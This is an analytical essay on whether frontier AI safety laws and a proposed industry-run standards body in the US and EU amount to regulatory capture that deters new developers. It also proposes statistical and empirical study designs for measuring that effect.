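California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, was a better test of the companies in 2024. It would have required developers to undergo yearly audits and take precautions against catastrophic harm, but only for models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, including removing the state's power to sue before a catastrophe happened. After legislators made many of those changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits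 probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

SB 1047 would have been a poor tool for keeping competitors out of frontier development, because its cost threshold spared nearly all start-ups and left the burden on the leading developers, most of which opposed it. Their opposition is what one would expect from firms that simply wanted to avoid compliance costs, so it is weak evidence about whether they would welcome rules that did deter entry. Whether the veto amounts to corrosive capture depends on whether the bill was in the public interest and whether the firms' lobbying caused the veto. Newsom's stated reason was that a law focused on the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

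Developers took milder positions on SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, shortly before it passed. OpenAI had urged Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state law if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have served the reasonable aim of avoiding duplicated work, but it would also have favored OpenAI, which already had such an agreement, over a newcomer that still had to obtain one.

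In New York, the political fund Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. The fund began with more than $100 million in commitments, and its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. When the governor signed the act in December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support while calling for a federal law. A later amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their previous level. This moved the law in the industry's favour, as corrosive capture would, but establishing capture would also require evidence that industry pressure caused the cut and that the smaller fines protect the public less well.

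This record fits poorly with the idea that compliance costs are negligible for everyone, since companies don't usually spend so heavily on a law that costs them nothing. They may have been more concerned about liability, delays or stricter laws to follow than about the paperwork. The record also fits poorly with a united campaign by incumbents to build barriers, because the incumbents disagreed and more of them opposed the strictest bill than supported it.

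### The accusation against Anthropic

The strongest case for attempted capture concerns Anthropic, which David Sacks accused in October 2025 of running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering. Sacks also says Anthropic wrote the draft federal bill. If it did, that would be evidence of action by an incumbent, which most accusations of capture lack. The bill's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would also cover smaller rivals that the state laws don't. But the EU already uses that threshold, so Anthropic could have chosen it without a commercial motive. A clause that made compliance harder for open-weight developers without improving safety would be much stronger evidence than the threshold.

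Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in 2025 that start-ups are among the company's most important customers, and that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties. Both points are true, but neither rules out self-interest. Stigler observed that butter producers want to suppress margarine and encourage the production of bread. Similarly, a model developer gains when many start-ups build applications on its models and few train competing ones. Start-ups that build applications remain free of the main duties as long as they don't train frontier models, while those that train competing frontier models lose the exemption once their revenue reaches $500 million.

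### A standards body run by the leading developers

Who should control AI safety standards became a practical question in 2026. In July, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves under the supervision of a federal agency.

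*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies hope to launch the body, whose name is tentative, by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies have not said how it would enforce its decisions. Unlike FINRA, it would have no government oversight.

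Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails and says the dispute is over who writes them. Several supporters of regulation hold a similar view. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls it foolish to say no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler wants the laboratories' decisions to serve the public interest.

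The plan fits the capture prediction about control, since incumbents would found the body and presumably fund it. The evidence of their intent counts against capture. Stan reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, which stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Firms that wanted to use standards against rivals would more likely have avoided a federal supervisor, unless they expected to capture it too.

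The power to certify auditors deserves the most attention. If customers or Illinois officials accepted only auditors certified by the new body, the incumbents would influence the cost and length of their challengers' audits. There is no indication in the reported plan that this will happen.

### When standard-setting breaks antitrust law

*Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (The Monopoly Problem, 2026), by the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, reviews American courts' long experience with competitors who write standards together. About 600 private standards organisations operate in the United States, and courts usually defer to them. Under the "rule of reason" that courts now apply, a challenger must show that the organisation has market power and that its standard actually restricts competition. A body that covers a whole industry usually has market power. To prove the restriction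 on competition, the challenger in an influential case about commercial refrigerators had to show either discrimination against its product or conduct that was plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable.

Allied Tube, a case that Hovenkamp discusses, comes close to the proof of capture that Carpenter and Moss ask for. The National Fire Protection Association writes an electrical code that many governments adopt as law. In 1980 it was about to approve plastic conduit (tubing for electrical wires), which competed with steel conduit. According to the Supreme Court's 1988 opinion, steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The recruits had instructions to vote regardless of the merits, so intent and action are both documented. Because the margin was only four votes, the recruits almost certainly decided the result.

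Nobody has produced evidence like this about AI standards, and the proposed body doesn't exist yet. The case suggests which records to ask for once the body exists: who can join, how members vote, who pays for their attendance, and whether it rejects newcomers' models for reasons it does not apply to its founders' models.

### The proposed antitrust exemption

The leading companies have also asked for protection from antitrust law. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill, introduced by Senators Banks and Schiff in July 2026, that would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would let them slow development together. The headline indicates that the administration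 saw this as an attempt to keep rivals out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

Hovenkamp is sceptical of any bare agreement to restrain innovation, because competitors would choose the pace that maximises their profits, which would almost certainly be much slower than the best pace for the public. Courts have generally rejected such agreements, though he accepts that a serious enough threat might change this. He prefers a properly run standards organisation, whose members could still agree not to release a product that it had found unsafe. Lawyers disagree about whether even this arrangement needs new legal protection. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors about this, and one of the answers it offered them was that existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation.

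Large developers could profit by agreeing to slow down. In the earlier invented example, a new model earned a large developer $200 million a month for twelve months. An agreement that extended this period to fifteen months would be worth another $600 million, plus the money saved on training. But if the agreement bound only the leaders, other developers could use the extra three months to catch up, so a cartel would want a law that slowed them too.

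A developer that sincerely feared an uncontrolled race would ask for rules that bind other companies, because a pause by the most careful companies does little good if others keep going. A developer that wanted to limit competition might ask for the same rules, so the request is consistent with both motives. Many executives probably have both and may not know which matters more.

The companies' behaviour is more informative when safety conflicts with commercial interest. Anthropic put itself at a disadvantage and gave its rivals time when it delayed its next model without waiting for them to do the same. OpenAI lost sales when it shelved a model that had failed the company's own tests. These decisions are some evidence of sincerity, although a company might accept such losses to gain legislators' trust.

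The details of a company's proposal can also help distinguish capture from economies of scale. Amodei wants a legal "speed limit" on the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, and Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself (Parekh 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0*). A legal limit covering only the most capable models would mainly slow Anthropic and its closest competitors. If it also covered a developer whose best model was a year behind, it would make catching up harder, and Anthropic would need to explain what danger that developer's model poses.

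## Study designs that could settle the question for frontier AI

A rule may or may not have kept other firms out, regardless of who wanted it. Checking this by counting new frontier developers before and after the rule takes effect would take decades because so few firms enter.

### How long a count would take

Suppose entry falls from four firms a year before a rule to three a year after it, a drop of 25 percent. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists (80 percent power), and accept a 5 percent risk of reporting an effect when there is none.

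Counts of rare, independent events usually follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The CBU statistics Wiki's *A quick method for performing power analyses on Poisson counts* takes the square root of each count and treats the result as normally distributed. The square root of a Poisson count has a variance of about 1/4, whatever the mean, so the difference between two such square roots has a variance of about 1/2 and a standard deviation of about 0.707.

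Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the number of entrants per year before and after the rule, and let T be the number of years in each period. The expected difference between the square roots is √T(√λ₁ − √λ₂). A test at the 5 percent level requires a difference of 1.96 standard deviations. For the study to reach that 80 percent of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, or 2.80 in total. Therefore

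√T(√λ₁ − √λ₂) = 2.80 × 0.707 = 1.98

T = 3.92 / (√λ₁ − √λ₂)²

If entry fell from four entrants a year to three, the denominator would be 0.0718 and T would be about 55 years. The study would then need 55 years of data before the rule, covering about 219 entrants, and 55 years after it, covering about 164. If entry fell from four a year to two, the denominator would be 0.343 and T would be about 11 years.

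| Entrants per year before the rule | Years needed on each side to detect a 25% fall | Years needed on each side to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55 | 11 |
| 10 | 22 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 5.5 | 1.1 |

The first model above 10²⁵ FLOP came out in 2023, so fewer than 11 years of earlier data exist. Adding a comparison group would lengthen the wait, because its count also varies by chance. If researchers found an unaffected region that also had four entrants a year, they would need about 109 years on each side to detect the 25 percent fall.

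Counting entrants over a short period can also mislead. With two years of data on each side of the rule, the expected numbers are eight entrants before and six after, and the study has only about an 8 percent chance of detecting the fall. If eight firms entered before the rule, the fall would be statistically significant only if no more than two entered after it. The estimated fall would then be at least 75 percent, three times the true one. If the counts were eight and six, the margin of error would run from a fall of about three quarters to more than a doubling, so the study could not rule out a large fall in entry.

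Counting entrants is more practical in the markets for small models or applications, which 40 or more companies may enter in a year, but those markets are different from frontier AI.

### Six designs with more observations

Researchers can learn more from each firm by measuring its costs, job advertisements, release dates or decisions.

| Design | Data and comparison | Result that would support deterrence | Result that would count against it | Main threat |
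|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance accounts | Spending caused by the rules, as a share of investment, at developers of different sizes | The smallest covered developers pay a large share | Every covered developer pays a small share | Developers decide what to call compliance |
| Job advertisements | Compliance work in advertisements from covered and uncovered AI companies, before and after a duty begins | It rises at covered companies, and most at small ones | It rises equally at both, or at neither | Start-ups often hire without advertising |
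| Bunching | Developers just below 10²⁶ FLOP or $500 million, compared with a smooth curve | A cluster forms below the threshold and moves when the threshold moves | Developers cross without pausing | There are too few developers |
| Release dates | Delays in the EU and Britain, for models above and below 10²⁵ FLOP, before and after August 2026 | Delays grow only in the EU and only above 10²⁵ FLOP | The gap between the EU and Britain stays the same | Privacy law also causes delays |
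| Interviews and choice experiments | Founders' and investors' past decisions, and their choices between invented ventures | Founders with money and chips gave up because of the rules | They gave up for lack of money, chips or staff | People may answer strategically |
| Structural entry model | Entry, exit, revenue and costs in the actual market, compared with a simulated market without the rule | Removing the rule adds firms | Removing it changes little, with a narrow margin of error | The result depends on the model's assumptions |

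### Compliance accounts

Under a standard account of compliance costs, every developer would report the same items. The Future Society's categories (internal evaluation, external evaluation, and documentation and quality management) are a reasonable start, and regulators could add official fees, computing power used for tests, and days of delay. Developers would also state how much they would have spent on each item without the rule and support that figure with evidence, such as a budget from before the law passed.

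This design needs far fewer firms than a study that counts entrants. If honest accounts from six small developers all show an added cost near 1 percent of investment, the typical cost is very unlikely to be 10 percent.

Getting honest accounts of compliance costs is harder. Casper and colleagues propose auditable reports for development costs, and these would suit compliance costs too. Developers could estimate what they can't measure, as accountants do with the fair value of an asset, and regulators could publish acceptable margins of error.

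Casper and colleagues worry that developers will understate development costs to stay under a legal threshold. In a study that measures compliance cost as a share of investment, a developer that wants lighter rules has a reason to overstate the compliance cost and understate the investment. The study therefore has to define investment as well as compliance cost, because the choice of definition for investment changed GPT-4's compliance share more than tenfold.

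Voluntary accounts would also come from an unrepresentative group. An official at the EU's AI Office said in March that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, but larger ones had hesitated to share information, including a mandatory summary of their training data (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Researchers can't compare developers by size if the large ones don't take part.

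Researchers could measure one cost directly in Illinois by comparing developers' accounts for 2027 and 2028, before and after the state's audit duty begins. The difference would show how much the audit added to their costs, net of any savings on voluntary audits it replaced. Researchers would need to collect the 2027 figures promptly, because developers could adjust their recollections later.

### Job advertisements

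Job advertisements can show compliance work that developers don't report. Researchers could search AI developers' advertisements for regulatory duties, as Trebbi and colleagues did for the whole economy, and compare developers of different sizes.

Suppose the share of job advertisements that mention regulatory duties rises from 2 to 5 percent at covered developers and from 2 to 4 percent at AI companies not covered by the rules. The difference-in-differences estimate of the rules' effect is then one percentage point. If the rise is three points at small covered developers and half a point at large ones, the burden is heavier for small developers, as critics claim.

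But job advertisements don't cover outside help. Trebbi and colleagues cite surveys in which outside advisers account for only 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing. The Future Society estimates that external evaluation accounts for 29 percent of compliance costs for the largest model, although that includes some of the developer's own staff. AI agents may also take over compliance work, so the work could exist even if no one advertises for it. And a developer might hire safety researchers whatever the law requires, so a study should search the advertisements for duties specific to the law, such as preparing incident reports for a regulator.

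### Why bunching is weak evidence here

Bunching analysis worked for banks because hundreds of them were near the $10 billion threshold and changed size slowly. There are few frontier developers, so chance could easily look like bunching. If a smooth curve predicts two developers just below 10²⁶ FLOP, researchers would still find four or more about one time in seven by chance alone.

Training compute can also grow so fast that developers spend little time near the threshold. If a developer's largest training run triples every year, it goes from 8 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about two and a half months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count (2025)* forecasts 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, with the number crossing that threshold rising each year. This range is too wide to serve as a counterfactual for a rule that might deter one developer in four.

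A developer may stay below the threshold for reasons other than the law. Anthropic's more efficient training has kept most of its frontier models at or below 10²⁶ FLOP, which would look like bunching on a graph. The American export-control framework of 2025 also used a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, so even developers who deliberately stayed below it may not have been responding to state safety laws. Errors in estimates of training compute would also make any cluster harder to detect.

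A developer also has less reason to limit its growth if the threshold may soon change. Legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million during debate on the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and California's yearly review could lead to further changes. But a revision could improve the test, because a cluster that moved with the threshold would be hard to explain by chance or efficiency.

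The absence of bunching would also be weak evidence, because a founder who never starts a laboratory won't appear in the data.

### Release dates after August 2026

Researchers could extend GovAI's dataset of model releases to 2028, past the start of EU enforcement, and add smaller developers. They would again compare the EU with Britain, which has no AI Act. Also comparing models above and below 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for the Act's heavier duties, would help separate the effect of those duties from anything else that made Europe less attractive.

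GovAI recorded about 47 releases a year. Detecting a doubling in the share of delayed models, from 11 to 22 percent, would take about 175 releases on each side of the comparison, or a little under four years of releases at that rate. It might take longer, because one dispute with a regulator can delay several of a company's models, which then don't count as independent observations.

Another problem is that delays were generally becoming rarer before enforcement of the AI Act, according to GovAI, possibly because companies had built up their compliance departments or regulators had clarified privacy law. If that trend continued, it could hide an effect of the Act, unless Britain followed it too.

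The United States is also a less reliable baseline than it was. If a government review delays an American release by a month, the gap between American and European release dates may shrink even though releasing a model in Europe has become no easier. Researchers should therefore compare the EU directly with Britain and separately record limited releases to selected customers.

Even a clear result would concern sales in Europe. A developer that releases a model late in Paris has still entered the market.

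### Asking founders and investors

Of the six designs, only interviews would let researchers directly observe people who gave up on entering. Researchers could find them through investors, who keep records of proposals they turned down, and cloud companies, which know which customers cancelled large orders for computing power. They could also approach people who left a leading laboratory to found a company and returned within a year.

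Before mentioning regulation, the interviewer should ask why the founder stopped, and then ask for documents from the time, such as an investment memo or a lawyer's advice. If the founder had already secured money and chips and then gave up because of an audit requirement, that is good evidence for the critics. A founder with neither may sincerely blame the rules but would probably have failed anyway.

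Even a sample of 30 abandoned plans would be informative. If safety rules were not the deciding factor in any of them, and the plans were typical, researchers could be fairly confident that safety rules were the deciding factor in less than about 10 percent of all abandoned plans.

Researchers could instead run a choice experiment, in which investors choose between hypothetical ventures. An investor might compare a laboratory that needs $500 million and can release its models immediately with one that needs $450 million but must wait a month for approval. Researchers would randomly vary the capital required, the wait and the chance of success across many such pairs. If investors are on average indifferent between these two laboratories, the month's wait deters them as much as an extra $50 million in required capital would.

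The experiment can also test an assumption behind most cost estimates, that a dollar spent on compliance deters investors as much as a dollar spent on chips. If the compliance dollar deters them three times as much, they are probably reacting to something besides the cost, such as fear that stricter rules will follow. If 150 investors made 12 choices each, researchers would have 1,800 choices to analyze, though these would be less informative than choices from 1,800 different investors.

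Investors may answer surveys strategically, since they can say that an audit would stop a deal without having to cancel one, and the answer may help them get a lighter rule. A fund with a large stake in a leading laboratory could instead call the costs trivial to preserve a barrier against rivals. According to ActuIA, the results of a survey of 113 start-ups and 7 venture funds on the EU's AI Act went to members of the European Parliament. Investors who expect legislators to read their answers have a reason to exaggerate, though this doesn't show that anyone in that survey did.

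Choice experiments reduce this problem because regulation is only one of several features of each start-up, but an investor can still guess the purpose. Researchers could discourage false answers by promising to introduce each investor to real start-ups like the ones they chose. An investor who pretended to avoid every regulated start-up would then miss introductions to promising ones.

### A structural entry model

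An AI version of Ryan's cement model would use data on entry, exit, prices and investment to simulate the market without the safety rules. It could also estimate the effect on concentration, which the other five designs don't measure.

Cement had many regional markets, each with its own plants and demand. Frontier AI has something closer to one world market, so researchers have very few decisions to learn from. And as the five-firm example showed, an added cost of 1 or 2 percent usually leaves the number of firms unchanged.

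A structural model therefore can't estimate a small compliance cost from entry alone. It would have to take the cost from compliance accounts and investors' reactions from the choice experiments, then calculate how many firms the rule removes. Its main weakness would be its assumptions about what developers expect to earn, because a small change in expected earnings from a distant market could outweigh the whole effect of the rule.

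### Who could supply the data

New York is in the best position to start. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's new AI oversight office opened its registration portal on 10 November and that large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, their disclosure statements must contain "all the information required by the office". The office can also consider additional reporting duties that promote safety and transparency.

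The required statement will already help researchers, because the office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed one. Private companies must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of the company, or did in the previous five years, and must file again when a model changes owners. If the office shared these details, researchers could see when an incumbent buys a stake in a challenger. The office's charges will also give researchers an exact figure for at least one compliance cost.

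The act doesn't require developers to report what compliance costs them. The office could probably ask for this on its form, but developers might object. The act exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public-records requests but doesn't mention disclosure statements, so developers would have to rely on the general protection for trade secrets. The office is also very new. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the appointment in September.

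Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the audit report must describe the auditor's methods and list the people involved, but it doesn't have to state the auditor's fee. The state could add a line for the fee to the yearly disclosure statement, whose contents its emergency management agency decides.

California's review is less suitable. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department stopped accepting comments for the first review in June, told people not to submit confidential information, and may publish every response with the sender's name. The factors it must consider include how easily a developer can tell whether the law covers it, but not compliance costs. In Europe, according to Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office has been able to demand information from providers since August. Those powers exist to enforce the AI Act,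 so a cost survey might have to be voluntary.

The published requirements in New York and California don't mention collecting data on compliance costs. If several states began collecting it, they would need a secure way to combine it. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. States could use the same platform to share cost data.

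Private companies hold much of the remaining data. Auditors know what they charge, cloud companies know who reserved chips, and venture funds know which laboratories they rejected and why. They could give these records to a university under a confidentiality agreement.

These studies are somewhat urgent because the rules may change before anyone has measured their effects. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version of the act that would require independent, state-licensed audits and might limit the computing resources that AI companies use. If it passes in 2027, researchers without a baseline from before the change won't be able to separate its effects from those of the first version.

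### Results to agree on in advance

Both sides can explain away almost any result once they have seen it, so they should agree on what would change their minds and publish that agreement before the first accounts arrive.

Cournot's model gives one basis for choosing the cost thresholds. In the five-firm market, a compliance cost equal to 2 percent of the fixed cost of entry removes a firm about one time in fourteen, and a 10 percent cost does so about one time in three. The other numbers below are judgments that the two sides could negotiate.

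| Evidence | Should persuade critics that the rules deter few entrants | Should persuade defenders that the rules deter entry |
|---|---|---|
| Added cost for the smallest covered developers, as a share of investment, in audited accounts | Below 2% | Above 10% |
| Extra wait before release caused by the rules | Under a week for newcomers | At least a month longer for newcomers than for incumbents |
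| Thirty documented plans that founders abandoned after securing money and chips | Safety rules decided none of them | Safety rules decided nine or more |
| Change by 2029 in the gap between EU and British delays, for models above 10²⁵ FLOP | The margin of error rules out a rise of 10 percentage points | A statistically significant rise, with none for smaller models |

The first two rows should be read together, since a long wait can deter a start-up even when the paperwork costs little. If the choice experiment finds that a dollar of compliance deters investors three times as much as a dollar of chips, the cost in the first row should be tripled before comparing it with the limits. The last row should carry the least weight because it concerns releases rather than entry. Results that fall between the two columns should not change either side's view.

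The rows might also give conflicting results. If audited costs came to 1 percent but founders had abandoned ten of the thirty plans because of the rules, they would be reacting to something the accounts don't capture, perhaps uncertainty about future laws. The critics would then be right that the rules deter entry, but cutting the paperwork would do little to bring the founders back.
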